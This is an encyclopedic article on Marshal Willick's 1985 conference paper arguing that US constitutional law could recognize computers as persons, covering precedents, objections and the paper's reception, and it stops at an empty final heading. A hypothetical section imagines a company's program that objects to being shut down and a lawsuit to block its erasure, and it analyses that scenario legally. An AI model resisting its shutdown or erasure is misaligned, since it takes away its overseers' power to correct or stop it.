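# Marshal S. Willick's 1985 paper on the constitutional recognition of computers as persons

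## The paper, its author and the legal meaning of "person"

"Constitutional Law and Artificial Intelligence: The Potential Legal Recognition of Computers as 'Persons'" is a three-page paper by the American lawyer Marshal S. Willick. It asks whether US constitutional law could come to treat a computer as a person. Willick published it in August 1985 in the proceedings of the ninth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI-85), held in Los Angeles, where most of the papers dealt with technical subjects such as logic programming, machine vision and planning. The question matters legally because the US Constitution gives some of its most important protections to any "person" but does not define the word.

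### Where the paper appeared

Aravind K. Joshi edited the proceedings and Morgan Kaufmann published them, according to the computer science bibliography dblp's *9th IJCAI 1985* (1985). Willick's paper is on pages 1271 to 1273, in the second volume. The contents list of IJCAI's *Proceedings of the Ninth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1985) places it under "Panels" with thirteen other papers. "Artificial Intelligence and Legal Responsibility", by the British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, is at page 1267. A paper by Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot on representing the law in computer programs comes next, followed by Willick's.

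It is less certain who sat on the panel with Boden, because the contents list doesn't mark where one panel discussion ends and another begins. Boden's title is broad enough to cover Willick's paper and the three after it, by Jay BloomBecker, Yorick Wilks and Henry Thompson, so Willick probably spoke in the same session, though this is a guess from titles and page order. John Fox's "Judgement, Policy, and the Harmony Machine", which follows Thompson's paper, could belong to the same session or a different one.

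The neighboring papers, which give an idea of the genre, were short pieces for AI researchers. Wilks (1985), in *Responsible Computers?*, offered a "position paper" on blame and punishment for machines. BloomBecker (1985), in *Fifth Generation Computer Crime Law*, predicted that criminal law would have to redefine many of its offenses. Thompson (1985), in *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, called his paper a talk and hoped it would "provoke debate". Willick's three pages have room for the outline of a constitutional argument, but hardly for the full treatment of precedent expected in a law review.

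### The author

Willick was at the start of his career when the paper appeared in 1985. According to *Marshal Willick*, his profile page at the American Academy of Matrimonial Lawyers, he took his law degree at Georgetown in 1982 and was admitted to practice in Nevada that year and in California in 1983. He then became a family-law specialist in Las Vegas. He chaired the family law section of the Nevada State Bar from 1995 to 1997, was managing editor of the state's family law practice manual for a decade, and led the Academy's Nevada chapter from 2007 to 2010. None of the posts listed in the profile involved computers.

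His known writing on AI dates from the 1980s. Besides the 1985 paper, he wrote a longer article on AI and law for AI Magazine in 1983, and another for the Rutgers Computer & Technology Law Journal on professional malpractice and the use of computers as decision aids. Searches for these works may need two spellings of his first name. The contents page of AI Magazine's *Vol. 4 No. 2* (1983) has "Marshall S. Willick", while the 1985 paper and his professional profile have "Marshal". ML Anthology's index page, *Willick, Marshal S*, uses the later spelling and lists only the 1985 paper.

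### Legal, natural and constitutional persons

In ordinary speech a person is a human being, but in law a *legal person* is any entity, human or not, that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Only persons can sign contracts or file lawsuits, as the news site Local News Matters explains. Lawyers call a human being a *natural person*. Corporations, nonprofit organizations and limited liability companies are also legal persons, and lawyers call them *artificial persons* because the law creates them.

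Computers were not legal persons. Robert Freitas's article *The Legal Rights of Robots* described robots under the law of the time as "inanimate property without rights or duties" and added that computers had no standing in the judicial system. An owner could sell, alter or scrap a computer, and if it did damage, the injured party had to sue a human or a company.

The law can give an entity some of the rights and duties of a person without giving it all of them. A corporation can own land and sue, but it cannot vote or marry. A young child can own property but has only a limited power to make binding contracts. The question "is a computer a person?" is therefore really several narrower questions about particular rights and duties, which may have different answers.

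Willick's title concerns the status of a *constitutional person*, an entity protected by clauses of the US Constitution that use the word "person". This status is harder to take away than most. A legislature could repeal a law that let computers own bank accounts, but it could not repeal a constitutional protection by ordinary vote.

Even this status varies from clause to clause. The Fifth Amendment provides that no person shall "be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself", or be deprived of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Both clauses use the same word, "person", and corporations do have due process rights, yet the Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation cannot claim the protection against self-incrimination. A ruling that a computer was a person under one clause would therefore settle very little about its status under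 the others.

"Person" also differs from "citizen". The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, makes citizens of all persons born or naturalized in the United States and subject to its jurisdiction. It protects the "privileges or immunities" of citizens only, but guarantees due process and equal protection to "any person". The Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), when it protected Chinese applicants who were not citizens. San Francisco officials had refused them laundry permits while granting permits to nearly everyone else. Corporations are also persons but not citizens under the amendment. A computer is not born and no law allows it to be naturalized, so it seems unable to become a citizen, but that would not settle whether it could be a person.

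### What the Constitution guarantees to persons

*Due process* is the guarantee that government will not take life, liberty or property without lawful procedure. The Fifth Amendment applies it to the federal government and the Fourteenth to the states. In the usual case it means notice and some kind of hearing before an impartial decision-maker. How much of a hearing depends on a balance that the Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. (Courts also read the clauses to protect some liberties whatever procedure the government follows.)

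Even if a computer counted as a "person", it would still need a life, a liberty or some property that the government was trying to take. Property is the easiest to imagine, since a statute could let a machine own things. What would count as a machine's life is much less clear, because its owner may be able to copy the program, or stop it and restart it a month later.

*Equal protection* is the Fourteenth Amendment's rule that a state may not deny any person the equal protection of its laws. It does not require identical treatment. Courts uphold most legal distinctions if they are rationally related to a legitimate aim, but scrutinize distinctions such as race much more strictly. A state might therefore accept that a computer was a person and still treat it differently from a human being, if the state had a sufficient reason. The Fifth Amendment has no equal protection clause, but in *Bolling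 v. Sharpe* (1954) the Supreme Court held that its due process clause places a similar limit on the federal government.

Both guarantees bind only government. Lawyers call this the requirement of *state action*, meaning conduct attributable to government, and the Supreme Court made it a condition of the Fourteenth Amendment in the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883). It matters here because private companies and individuals own so many computers. If a court held that a certain computer was a constitutional person, the computer might have a due process claim if the police seized it, but not if the company that owned it switched it off, because no government would have acted. Protection against the owner would have to come from ordinary statutes or from a rule that also binds private parties, such as the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery.

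### How the law could come to recognize a new person

The Constitution uses the word "person" when it sets qualifications for office, provides for the census and protects people accused of crimes, but it never defines the word, so courts have to interpret it. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973) the Supreme Court reviewed the document's uses of the word, found that nearly all of them made sense only for people already born, and concluded that "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment does not include the unborn. (The Court overruled *Roe* in 2022 without deciding that point.) The same approach would count heavily against computers, because provisions such as the minimum age for the presidency and the return of fugitives do not fit them. It would also count against corporations, yet the Court has accepted corporations as persons since the 1880s. A court that looks mainly at the text and a court that looks mainly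 at the purpose of a protection could therefore reach opposite results about a machine, and both could cite precedent.

The first route to recognition is a court ruling. This requires a real dispute, but an entity that is not yet a legal person cannot ordinarily sue. A human being or a company would probably have to bring the case on the computer's behalf, or raise the issue while defending some interest of their own. The court would then decide only what the dispute required. A court can recognize a new kind of legal person with little argument. In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), the case usually cited for corporate personhood under the Fourteenth Amendment, the Chief Justice announced that the Court did not wish to hear argument on the question, and the written opinion did not discuss it. Later decisions treated the matter as settled.

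For most everyday purposes, the simplest way to grant legal personhood is by statute. State laws allow people to form corporations, and a federal law known as the Dictionary Act provides that "person" in acts of Congress includes corporations and partnerships unless the context indicates otherwise. A legislature could add computers to such a list, or give them a few chosen capacities, but it probably cannot fix the meaning of "person" in the Constitution. In 1981 Senator Jesse Helms introduced a bill declaring that, for Fourteenth Amendment purposes, the word covered all human life from conception. Many constitutional scholars objected that Congress could not overrule the Supreme Court this way, and the bill did not pass. In *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997) the Court held that Congress may enforce Fourteenth Amendment rights but may not change what they are. A statute can still help indirectly.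 Corporations existed under state law before the courts gave them constitutional protection, and a machine with statutory rights to property would have a stronger case for such protection than one without.

A constitutional amendment would settle the matter with the most authority, but it is also the hardest route. Two-thirds of both houses of Congress, or a convention called at the request of two-thirds of the states, must propose it, and three-quarters of the states must ratify it. The opening sentence of the Fourteenth Amendment, for example, reversed the Supreme Court's holding in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) that Black Americans could not be citizens of the United States. An amendment could also exclude computers from personhood, even if courts had already recognized them as persons.

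A machine may also be able to gain some of the benefits of legal personhood without being recognized as a person. Roberts (1983), in the trade-magazine article *New applications raise social and legal issues*, suggested that as companies came to run on AI, the line between company and computer could blur, so that a computer would indirectly possess the rights of a corporation. He thought it would then be difficult to deny intelligent machines full membership in society. The first claim is plausible, but the second does not follow as a matter of law, because the corporation would still be the legal person and whoever controlled it could replace the computer at any time.

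### What computers could do in 1985

The machines of the day were far from all of this. The most practical AI programs were expert systems, which applied rules gathered from human specialists to a narrow task. Paper titles that dblp lists for IJCAI-85 mention systems for diagnosing headaches and facial pain, forecasting storms and finding faults in the loading of liquid oxygen for the Space Shuttle. Roberts considered some earlier expert systems, such as those for identifying plant diseases and prospecting for metals, comparable to human specialists at their one job. Outside that job they had almost no knowledge of the world. He described how hard it was to get a program to interpret "Can you get me data" as a polite command rather than a question about its abilities, and he expected that researchers would not achieve general-purpose vision for some time.

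AI researchers also worried about their field's publicity. In a panel discussion that AI Magazine (1985) printed that fall, panelists asked whether business and military customers expected too much, and raised the danger of an "AI Winter", a collapse of interest and funding. The word "potential" in Willick's title fits this caution, since no one at the conference had a machine with a serious claim to be a person. Among researchers, Thompson assumed that people could in principle build something with any capacity found in human intelligence, but he placed broadly intelligent systems in the "unforeseeably distant future".

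## The constitutional argument for recognizing computers as persons

Willick's central prediction was that computers would become so much like people that American law would accept them as persons, as it had accepted others before them. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, gives the fullest later account of the argument, quoting mainly from the longer AI Magazine article of 1983. The 1985 paper is, in its own words, "largely abstracted from" that article and, according to Harris, has no other citations. The two versions therefore probably share a main line of argument, but Harris does not record which examples the three-page paper keeps.

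### The steps of the argument

Willick started from technical progress and what he called the "increasing similarity between humans and machines". He had in mind a future computer that could match human abilities, far beyond the expert systems of the day. He looked at how the law had settled the status of slaves, the dead, fetuses, children, corporations and people with intellectual disabilities. He argued from analogy, meaning that a new case should be decided like an earlier one because the two are alike in the respects that matter. He concluded that "computers will be acknowledged as persons", perhaps soon. He thought a movement for the "emancipation" of intelligent computers could arise and succeed quickly, because computers were improving by orders of magnitude.

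Besides making this prediction, Willick argued that rights for computers would serve "justice in a society of equals under the law". He wrote that once machines duplicated human capabilities perfectly, "distinctions may constitute mere prejudice". Requiring perfect duplication let him defend machine rights in principle without defending them for any machine that existed. He also asked "how many rights" a computer should have, so he did not treat personhood as all or nothing. Harris does not list the rights Willick expected, though "emancipation" suggests at least some freedom from ownership.

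Willick's prediction that courts will recognize computers needs different support from his recommendation that they should. It needs evidence about how judges behave, and the evidence since 1985 is discouraging. A 2021 survey of American decisions, cited in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), found little support among judges for expanding the kind of personhood that corporations have. This counts more against recognition coming "soon" than against it coming at all, because no judge had a machine with human abilities to consider. According to the magazine article *Man And The Machines* (2004), the legal scholar Christopher Stone thought that rights seldom come in the abstract and usually have to wait for a real dispute.

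Willick's recommendation depends on what legal personhood is for. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) distinguishes an instrumental rationale, which treats personhood as a convenient fiction for handling responsibility and commerce, from an inherent one, which treats it as recognition of an entity's moral worth. Willick appeals to the inherent rationale when he writes of equals and prejudice, but corporate personhood, one of his main precedents, rests mostly on the instrumental one. Even if he is right that the law has accepted many kinds of person, it has done so for different reasons, so he can't simply count every example as support for the same argument.

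### Slaves, corporations and the unborn

Harris's summary lists kinds of precedent but names no court decisions. All the cases used here to test the analogies, including *Dred Scott*, *Santa Clara* and *Roe*, are additions to Willick's argument as Harris reports it.

The analogy to slavery has the most moral force, because it shows that American law could treat people as property and be badly wrong. It helps less with the constitutional question. The 1857 *Dred Scott* ruling on citizenship kept Scott's suit out of federal court, but nobody in the case doubted that he was human. The original Constitution used the word "persons" for enslaved people in the clauses on counting the population and returning fugitives. In *United States v. Amy* (1859), Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman accused of stealing a letter from the mail was a "person" punishable under a federal statute.

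The law of slavery thus contradicted itself, treating enslaved people as persons when it punished them and as property when they claimed rights. Abolitionists could attack that contradiction, but a computer's lawyer in 1985 had no similar one to attack. The law consistently treated a computer as a thing, which had no rights and, as *The Legal Rights of Robots* pointed out, could not commit a felony.

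The way slavery ended supports Willick's view that legal status can change, but not the view that judges will change it quickly because they notice a resemblance. Some judges and juries did free individuals. Missouri law allowed enslaved people to sue for their freedom, and Scott won before a St. Louis jury in 1850, though the state's supreme court later reversed the verdict. His claim relied on his having lived on free soil, so he did not have to prove that he resembled a free man. General abolition took a civil war and the Thirteenth Amendment, nearly ninety years after independence.

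By contrast, the courts extended constitutional protection to corporations, which aren't human, without an amendment. The Supreme Court gave no reasons in *Santa Clara*, but Justice Stephen Field had done so four years earlier in a related railroad tax case, *County of San Mateo v. Southern Pacific*. He argued that courts should look through the corporation to the people who compose it and protect them. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), a case about a religious freedom statute, when it said that the purpose of giving rights to corporations is to protect the people involved in them.

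That reasoning does not apply to a computer. A court that looks past the machine to the people behind it finds an owner, who is already a person and whose interests may be directly opposed to the machine's. For example, a company that wants to erase a program does not benefit from the program having rights.

Corporations are more useful to Willick on the question of how many rights a computer might get, because they hold some constitutional rights but not others. In a lecture on constitutional personhood, the lawyer Michael Rivard (2007) listed freedom of speech and protection against double jeopardy among their rights. He found no consistent legal basis in the cases for deciding who is a constitutional person. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, similarly writes that American law has never had a single definition of a person. A judge would therefore have some room to recognize a computer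 as a person, and just as much to refuse.

*Roe* is the hardest of the three cases for Willick. Its reading of the constitutional text counts against computers. The Court also acknowledged that the law already protected the unborn in some inheritance and injury cases, usually on condition of live birth, but still refused to infer that they were persons under the Fourteenth Amendment. A court could likewise refuse to infer that a computer is a person because it has a few statutory rights.

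Susan Fonseca-Klein (2008), an attorney who examined how an intelligent machine might sue, used *Roe* in this way. She also relied on the amendment's phrase "born or naturalized", but this point is weaker because the phrase concerns only citizenship.

*Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which overruled *Roe*, left open whether the unborn are persons. Later that year the Court declined to hear *Doe v. McKee*, a Rhode Island case that raised the question. *Roe*'s reading of "person" is no longer binding precedent, though judges may still find it persuasive. Even a future ruling that the unborn are persons might do little to support personhood for computers, because it would most likely rest on the fetus being a living member of the human species, which a computer is not.

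The rest of Willick's list has a similar problem. The law carries out the wishes of the dead through their wills, but in *Whitehurst v. Wright* (1979) a federal appeals court held that a dead person is no longer a person for constitutional purposes. Children do have constitutional rights, including the right to due process in juvenile court that the Supreme Court recognized in *In re Gault* (1967), but they do not have to pass a test of ability to get them.

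The case closest to Willick's language is *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center*, decided in July 1985, a month before the conference. The Supreme Court held that a Texas city could not require a special permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities, because the requirement appeared to rest on "irrational prejudice". Willick makes the same kind of charge with the phrase "mere prejudice". But the city had never denied that the residents were persons. Equal protection forbids unjustified distinctions between persons, so it can't by itself establish that a computer is one. Willick has to prove that separately before he can call the distinction prejudice in the constitutional sense.

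### The objection from human membership

The excluded people on Willick's list were always human, and the law's mistake was to deny or ignore what followed from that. Corporations are not human, but humans own them and act for them. A serious objection, then, is that there is no precedent for a constitutional person with no human being in it or behind it. The Supreme Court came close to stating this idea in *Levy v. Louisiana* (1968), which struck down a rule that kept children born outside marriage from suing over their mother's death. The Court said such children "are humans, live, and have their being", and so were clearly persons.

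An op-ed published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, argues that people can reassure themselves that humans are "pulling the levers" of a corporation, but would have no such reassurance about an AI person. The op-ed suggests that this difference might justify tighter limits on AI personhood. It adds that an AI system may seem more like a human being than a corporation does, which could weigh against such limits.

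Willick could best reply by asking why being human matters. If the answer is that humans can think, have plans for their lives and live with others under shared rules, a machine that could do all of this would have the same claim. In *Do Androids Dream?*, the law professor F. Patrick Hubbard (2011) later proposed a similar test. He would grant a legal right to personhood to an artifact that can interact with its environment and engage in complex thought and communication, has a sense of itself and a concern for achieving its own plan of life, and can live in a community with others based on at least mutual self-interest.

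Such a test need not exclude newborn babies and some people with severe disabilities, because Hubbard's capacities can be sufficient for personhood without being necessary. Human beings would be persons by birth, as they are now, and an artifact could qualify by what it can do. This is also the best way to repair Willick's use of children and disabled people. They have rights whatever their abilities, so their cases can't show that ability earns rights, but they are compatible with ability being a second way to qualify as a person.

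The repaired argument is reasonable as moral philosophy but much weaker as constitutional law. A judge could accept that a machine has every capacity on Hubbard's list and still conclude that the ratifiers of the Fourteenth Amendment had only human beings and their associations in mind. Willick could answer that they didn't obviously have railroads in mind either. That answer would help him with a judge who reads the clause by its purpose, but probably not with one who reads it by its original meaning.

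Evidence is also a problem, because Hubbard requires a sense of self, and a machine might produce all the right words without having one. Harris cites the philosopher John Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" thought experiment, which Searle used to argue that a machine can appear to understand something without understanding it. Willick's standard of perfect "duplication" of human capabilities has the same problem if it covers only what a machine can do. A court might rely on behavior anyway, since that is all people have to go on with each other. But judges know that other people are built like themselves, and they would not know this about a computer.

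### An example: a computer facing erasure

This hypothetical case is not from Willick's paper. A private company in Nevada owns a computer running a program that converses, makes long-term plans and objects to being shut down. Two days before the company plans to erase the program and all its copies, a lawyer sues in federal court in the computer's name and asks for an order to stop the erasure. Lawyers argued a similar dispute, over an AI called BINA48, in a mock trial at the International Bar Association's 2003 meeting. The trial dealt with standing, slavery and equal protection.

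A computer's lawsuit may not reach the constitutional question. The federal rules of procedure leave a party's capacity to sue largely to state law, which gives computers none. The rules let a "next friend" sue for a child or an incompetent person, but there must be a person to represent. A court might treat a computer as courts have treated animals. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), the federal appeals court for the western states dismissed a suit in the name of the world's whales and dolphins because the statutes at issue did not let animals sue, though it said that the Constitution does not necessarily prevent Congress from allowing such suits. The Missouri freedom suits offer a better model for the computer because a legislature gave people held as property a limited right to go to court over their own status, but no legislature has given machines such a right.

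The court also needs jurisdiction, meaning authority over this kind of case. Fonseca-Klein thought this a major obstacle because a machine is neither a person nor a citizen. She is right about diversity jurisdiction, which covers disputes between citizens of different states. The other main kind of jurisdiction covers civil actions "arising under" federal law, and the statute doesn't specify who must bring them. A serious claim under the Fourteenth Amendment might well qualify, even if it later failed.

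Even if the judge lets the suit proceed and accepts Willick's argument that the computer is a person under the Fourteenth Amendment, the computer still loses for lack of state action. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the Supreme Court found no state action when a privately owned utility cut off a customer's electricity, even though the state regulated the utility heavily. Arguing that the government must step in to save the computer's life doesn't help either. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Court held that due process did not oblige county officials to protect a small boy from his violent father, and a computer is unlikely to be owed more protection than the boy was.

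The lawyer could try suing the state instead. Human beings are safe from private killing mainly because of homicide statutes, and a state that protected every person except computers would be denying some persons the protection of its laws. The Supreme Court noted in *DeShaney* that a state may not selectively deny protection to disfavored minorities. This is probably the computer's best constitutional argument, but it would take time. The state would need only a rational reason for the distinction, unless the court chose stricter review. Even if the computer won, the ruling would be against the state and might not stop the company on Friday.

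The Thirteenth Amendment, which does bind private owners, would be the natural basis for "emancipation", but the ruling on the Fourteenth Amendment would not settle whether the Thirteenth applies. Corporations are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, yet shareholders own them and may dissolve them, and this is not considered slavery. The computer would have to show that it was a person in the same sense as a human being. In *Tilikum v. Sea World* (2012), where an animal rights group sued on behalf of five captive orcas, a federal district court in California held that the Thirteenth Amendment protects only human beings.

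If the computer won its freedom, the company could demand compensation for its lost property. The Fourteenth Amendment expressly barred such claims by former slaveholders after the Civil War, but it has no similar provision for owners of machines. Other owners would also have reason to worry. In *Endowed by Their Creator?*, a Brookings essay built around imagined cases, Boyle (2016) has lawyers insist that if one artificial creation is unpatentable, a whole set of other patents must be invalid too.

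The result changes if the owner is a government agency, because erasure would then be state action. A computer with a constitutionally protected life or liberty could demand notice and a hearing before the agency erased its program. *The Legal Rights of Robots* describes a California sheriff who shot a mainframe in 1979 because it would not stop printing arrest records. If the mainframe had been a constitutional person, it might have had a case against him. But due process would normally guarantee a computer only a fair procedure, so an agency with a good enough reason could hold the hearing and then erase the program.

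## What the paper keeps and changes from the 1983 article

Willick's analogies all face the objection that every constitutional person so far has had a human being in it or behind it. The longer article from which he drew the 1985 paper included another argument, which starts with a human being and so avoids this objection, at least at first.

*Artificial Intelligence: Some Legal Approaches and Implications* appeared in the summer 1983 issue of AI Magazine (pages 5 to 16) and was the longest piece in the main section. According to the abstract, Willick discussed analogies that courts might draw in deciding whether intelligent machines are persons, and limits on such recognition. He also offered an alternative analysis in terms of *human/machine interfaces*, meaning combinations of a human being and a machine.

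The law could limit which machines it recognizes or which rights a recognized machine gets. Willick's standard of perfect duplication does the first, and his question about how many rights to grant concerns the second. The two are not easily reconciled. A perfect duplicate has the strongest claim to full rights, so by Willick's own reasoning, a court that gave it fewer would need a reason other than the fact that the duplicate is a machine. Limited rights make more sense for a less able machine, but the charge of prejudice does not support granting rights to such a machine.

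### The interface argument

In the abstract, Willick questions the legal status of human/machine combinations and notes how hard it is to fix a point where recognition must stop. The abstract does not give the steps of the argument, so the ones below are a reconstruction, and the medical and legal examples are additions.

A woman with an artificial hip is obviously still a person. Suppose that over many years surgeons also replace her heart, an arm, her kidneys and her eyes. Each operation seems too small a change to end her legal personhood. But if no single operation can end it, she would apparently still be a person when nothing biological was left, and the law would have recognized a person made entirely of machinery.

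The early steps had already happened when Willick wrote. In December 1982, about six months before the article appeared, surgeons at the University of Utah gave a retired dentist, Barney Clark, a mechanical heart. He lived for 112 days connected by hoses to an air compressor, and he remained a person under the law.

The patient's case is a better starting point than corporations or slavery. Nobody disputes that she is a person at the start, and the reason for protecting her stays the same throughout. Her personhood rests on moral worth, which *From Slaves to Synths?* calls the inherent rationale, and never on commercial convenience.

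### What the missing line proves

Philosophers call an argument of this form a *sorites*, from the Greek word for a heap, because taking one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap. Let P(n) mean "a human being with n percent of the body replaced is a person". The argument needs two premises:

- P(0) is true.
- For every n from 0 to 99, if P(n) is true, then P(n + 1) is true.

Applying the second premise a hundred times gives P(100), the all-machine person.

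However, the second premise works just as well backward. Someone who is sure that an all-machine body can't be a person may start by denying P(100). The premise then makes P(99) false, and so on down to P(0), which would mean that ordinary human beings are not persons either. Since that is absurd, anyone who denies P(100) has to reject the second premise and accept that there is a cutoff somewhere, even without knowing where. The argument shows that P(0), the second premise and the denial of P(100) can't all be true, but not which one to give up.

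The law often draws lines through things that change gradually. Americans gain the constitutional right to vote at 18, though people mature over many years. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes defended such lines in his dissent in a 1928 tax case, *Louisville Gas & Electric v. Coleman*. He wrote that when a line is necessary but logic can't fix it exactly, courts should accept the legislature's choice unless it is very wide of any reasonable mark.

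Judges have less freedom to pick a number when they interpret the Constitution. In *Dobbs*, the Supreme Court criticized *Roe*'s line at fetal viability, partly because the *Roe* opinion lacked a proper justification for it. A ruling that a human being stops being a constitutional person at 60 percent replacement would be much harder to defend. The difficulty of drawing a line is therefore a good reason never to take personhood away from someone because of mechanical parts, but it does not show that the two ends of the scale are alike.

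The percentage of the body replaced is probably the wrong measure. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1981 model law that most states have adopted in some form, a person is dead when circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or when all functions of the entire brain have. A patient with a mechanical heart is alive because her blood still circulates, but if her whole brain irreversibly stops working, she is dead even if a ventilator keeps the rest of her body going. The law can deal with most of Willick's scale without much trouble, but the hard cases begin when surgeons start to replace the brain.

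Philosophers were discussing that case before Willick's article appeared. In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, replying to Searle's Chinese room, imagined replacing a brain's cells one at a time with chips, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. The patient would go on talking normally, but Pylyshyn argued that on Searle's view she would eventually stop meaning anything by her words. Searle later accepted that a patient's consciousness might shrink while her behavior stayed the same. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that experience would most likely survive, because otherwise it would have to fade or vanish without the patient noticing.

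A court could not settle this by watching the patient, since both sides expect her to behave the same way. It would also have to decide whether her brain functions had stopped or only moved to new hardware, which the 1981 model law does not address. The safest course would be to keep treating her as a person, because otherwise the court would have to declare a talking patient dead without being able to say which operation killed her.

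### Why a computer does not inherit the patient's status

If the court is right and the patient is still a person with nothing biological left, then a person does not need a living body. A judge could then no longer reject a computer's claim merely because the computer is made of silicon and metal.

It would not prove that any computer is a person, because the patient was already recognized as a person and the computer was not. The law can protect a status someone already has without granting it to others who are similar. In *Afroyim v. Rusk* (1967), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot take away a person's citizenship without that person's consent. An American who has lived in France for sixty years may therefore still be a U.S. citizen, while a French neighbor with the same habits, language and opinions is not.

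Willick's best reply would be to imagine a factory that builds a machine identical to the patient in every part, including her memories. If she is a person because of what she is now, so is the machine. If only her past makes her a person, the law is treating two identical beings differently because of where they came from, which looks much like the prejudice Willick had in mind.

This reply is strong as a moral argument, but it covers only a near-exact copy of someone who was once human. An intelligent computer would more likely work quite differently from a human brain, so a court would need another test of what matters, such as Hubbard's list of capacities. The court could apply that test directly to the computer, without the story about the patient.

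The law can also treat a machine as part of a person without treating it as a person. California's workers' compensation law counts damage to an artificial limb as an injury, so for that purpose the limb is part of the worker's body. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court joked that a visitor from Mars might take cell phones for a feature of human anatomy. It held that police usually need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, but the right belonged to the phone's owner. Many of Willick's interfaces could get strong legal protection in this way without the machine having any rights of its own.

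McNally and Inayatullah, both planners for Hawaii's courts, drew a similar scale in *The Rights of Robots* (1988). At one end they put a flesh-and-blood human with consciousness and a soul, and at the other an electronic gadget that runs a human-designed program. Between them came humans with mostly robotic parts and robots able to learn and create. The scale combines material and ability, which can vary separately, since a woman with artificial limbs and eyes keeps all her mental abilities and a robot can be creative without being made of flesh. But they sensibly put rights on a separate axis, so what an entity is made of does not by itself decide how much protection it gets. That axis runs from full human rights to none and includes robots that represent themselves and robots that have guardians.

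McNally and Inayatullah also expected that by the early 1990s there would be computers made from living material, which would fall nearer the middle of the scale than ordinary machines do. Progress was slower. In 2022 researchers in Melbourne reported that about 800,000 human and mouse brain cells, growing on an electrode array, had learned to play the video game *Pong*. The law does not treat the array as a person, so having human cells is not enough for personhood, and the patient's case suggests that it may not be necessary either.

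### From twelve pages to three

The 1985 paper had a quarter of the article's pages, a narrower title and almost no references.

| | 1983 article | 1985 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Place of publication | AI Magazine | IJCAI-85 proceedings, under "Panels" |
| Length | 12 pages | 3 pages |
| Subject in the title | Legal approaches to AI in general | Constitutional recognition of computers as persons |
| Works cited | Include Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979) | Only the 1983 article |

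The loss of references matters in a legal argument, because readers had to go back to AI Magazine to find the authority for a claim. One of the references was weak anyway. Harris checked a passage in McCorduck's history of AI that Willick had cited on recognizing intelligent machines as persons. In the 2004 edition, which Harris used, the passage appears to be about whether machines can be intelligent and think, not about their legal status. Willick's case depends on getting from machines that think to machines with legal status, so he needed to argue for that step more than to cite a source for it.

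It is less certain which precedents Willick kept. The 1985 title refers to constitutional recognition, so he more likely kept slavery and corporations, which produced famous constitutional rulings, than the wishes of the dead, which are mostly a matter of state inheritance law. He could easily have cut the interface argument, because the 1983 abstract presents it as an alternative to the analogies and the 1985 title mentions only computers. Harris does not discuss the argument in connection with either work. If Willick left it out, the shorter paper lacks his best answer to the objection from human membership.

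The clearest change is the constitutional focus, though it was not entirely new. The 1983 title could cover almost any legal question about AI, including who pays when an expert system gives bad advice, but the abstract is about courts and the status of "persons". The article's appeal to a society of equals under the law already resembled the idea of equal protection. Willick seems to have made the constitutional side of the article the whole subject of the 1985 paper.

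There is little sign that Willick became more or less confident between 1983 and 1985. "Potential" in the 1985 title sounds more cautious than the 1983 article's prediction that computers "will be acknowledged as persons". But the 1983 article also began by asking whether to extend that status to machines and still ended with the prediction, so the 1985 paper could have reached the same conclusion under a cautious title.

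The 1985 paper therefore condenses the 1983 article and, at least on the subject in its title, narrows it. It doesn't extend the article, because Willick doesn't add a precedent, answer an objection or follow the constitutional question further, for example by asking how state action would limit a computer's rights against a private owner. In three pages, he had room for little more than a sentence or two of this kind.

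## How the paper and its question have been received

Willick asked what the law might owe a computer. The papers printed after his focused more on the duties that computers, and the people who build and use them, might have to everyone else. Much of the legal writing that followed also addressed those duties rather than Willick's question.

### The neighboring papers

Wilks thought it was philosophically coherent to hold that computers already had some human attributes, and he considered how people might come to blame and punish them. Wein (1992) quotes him at length in *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts*. In those passages Wilks says that lawyers can usually find a human being behind a program, as they can behind a company, but he expected this to get harder.

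Wilks offered English dog law as a model. The keeper of a tiger is responsible for whatever it does, because the law treats tigers as simple machines that bite. A dog may bite once out of character, and only a habitual biter counts as savage. On this model, a machine could have some responsibility of its own without being a person. Wilks saw that punishment was the weak point. He thought people blame dogs much as they blame each other because dogs have bodies similar to human ones, and a program does not.

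BloomBecker called criminal law the "shock absorber of social change". He expected AI to force new definitions of crimes against people, property, public morality and public order, along with new standards of culpability and a new view of what punishment is for.

Responsibility and rights don't have to go together. A newborn has constitutional rights but no duties, so Willick's argument could succeed even for a machine that nobody knew how to punish. Wilks's dog takes some of the blame and has no constitutional rights, so a legislature could make computers liable for the damage they do without bringing them any closer to being constitutional persons.

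Thompson argued that people should never let a special-purpose system act without supervision in a complex job with serious consequences. Nobody can run a realistic field test of a system that launches nuclear missiles on warning, and a simulation includes only the circumstances its designers thought relevant, so it also misses anything the system's design overlooked. In 1960, radar echoes from the rising moon set off an American missile warning system that was working exactly to specification. A thermostat can be left unsupervised because temperature is nearly always the only thing that matters to whether the furnace should be on.

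Thompson concluded that work of this kind needs general intelligence, but he didn't think any examination could reliably detect that either. The only test he would trust was whether a system could "pass as human in the course of ordinary life". This is close to the standard of perfect duplication that Willick used to decide when a machine deserves protection, but Thompson was asking when a machine may have power over people. His argument was more useful in practice because it applied to systems that people were already proposing to build.

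### Who has cited Willick

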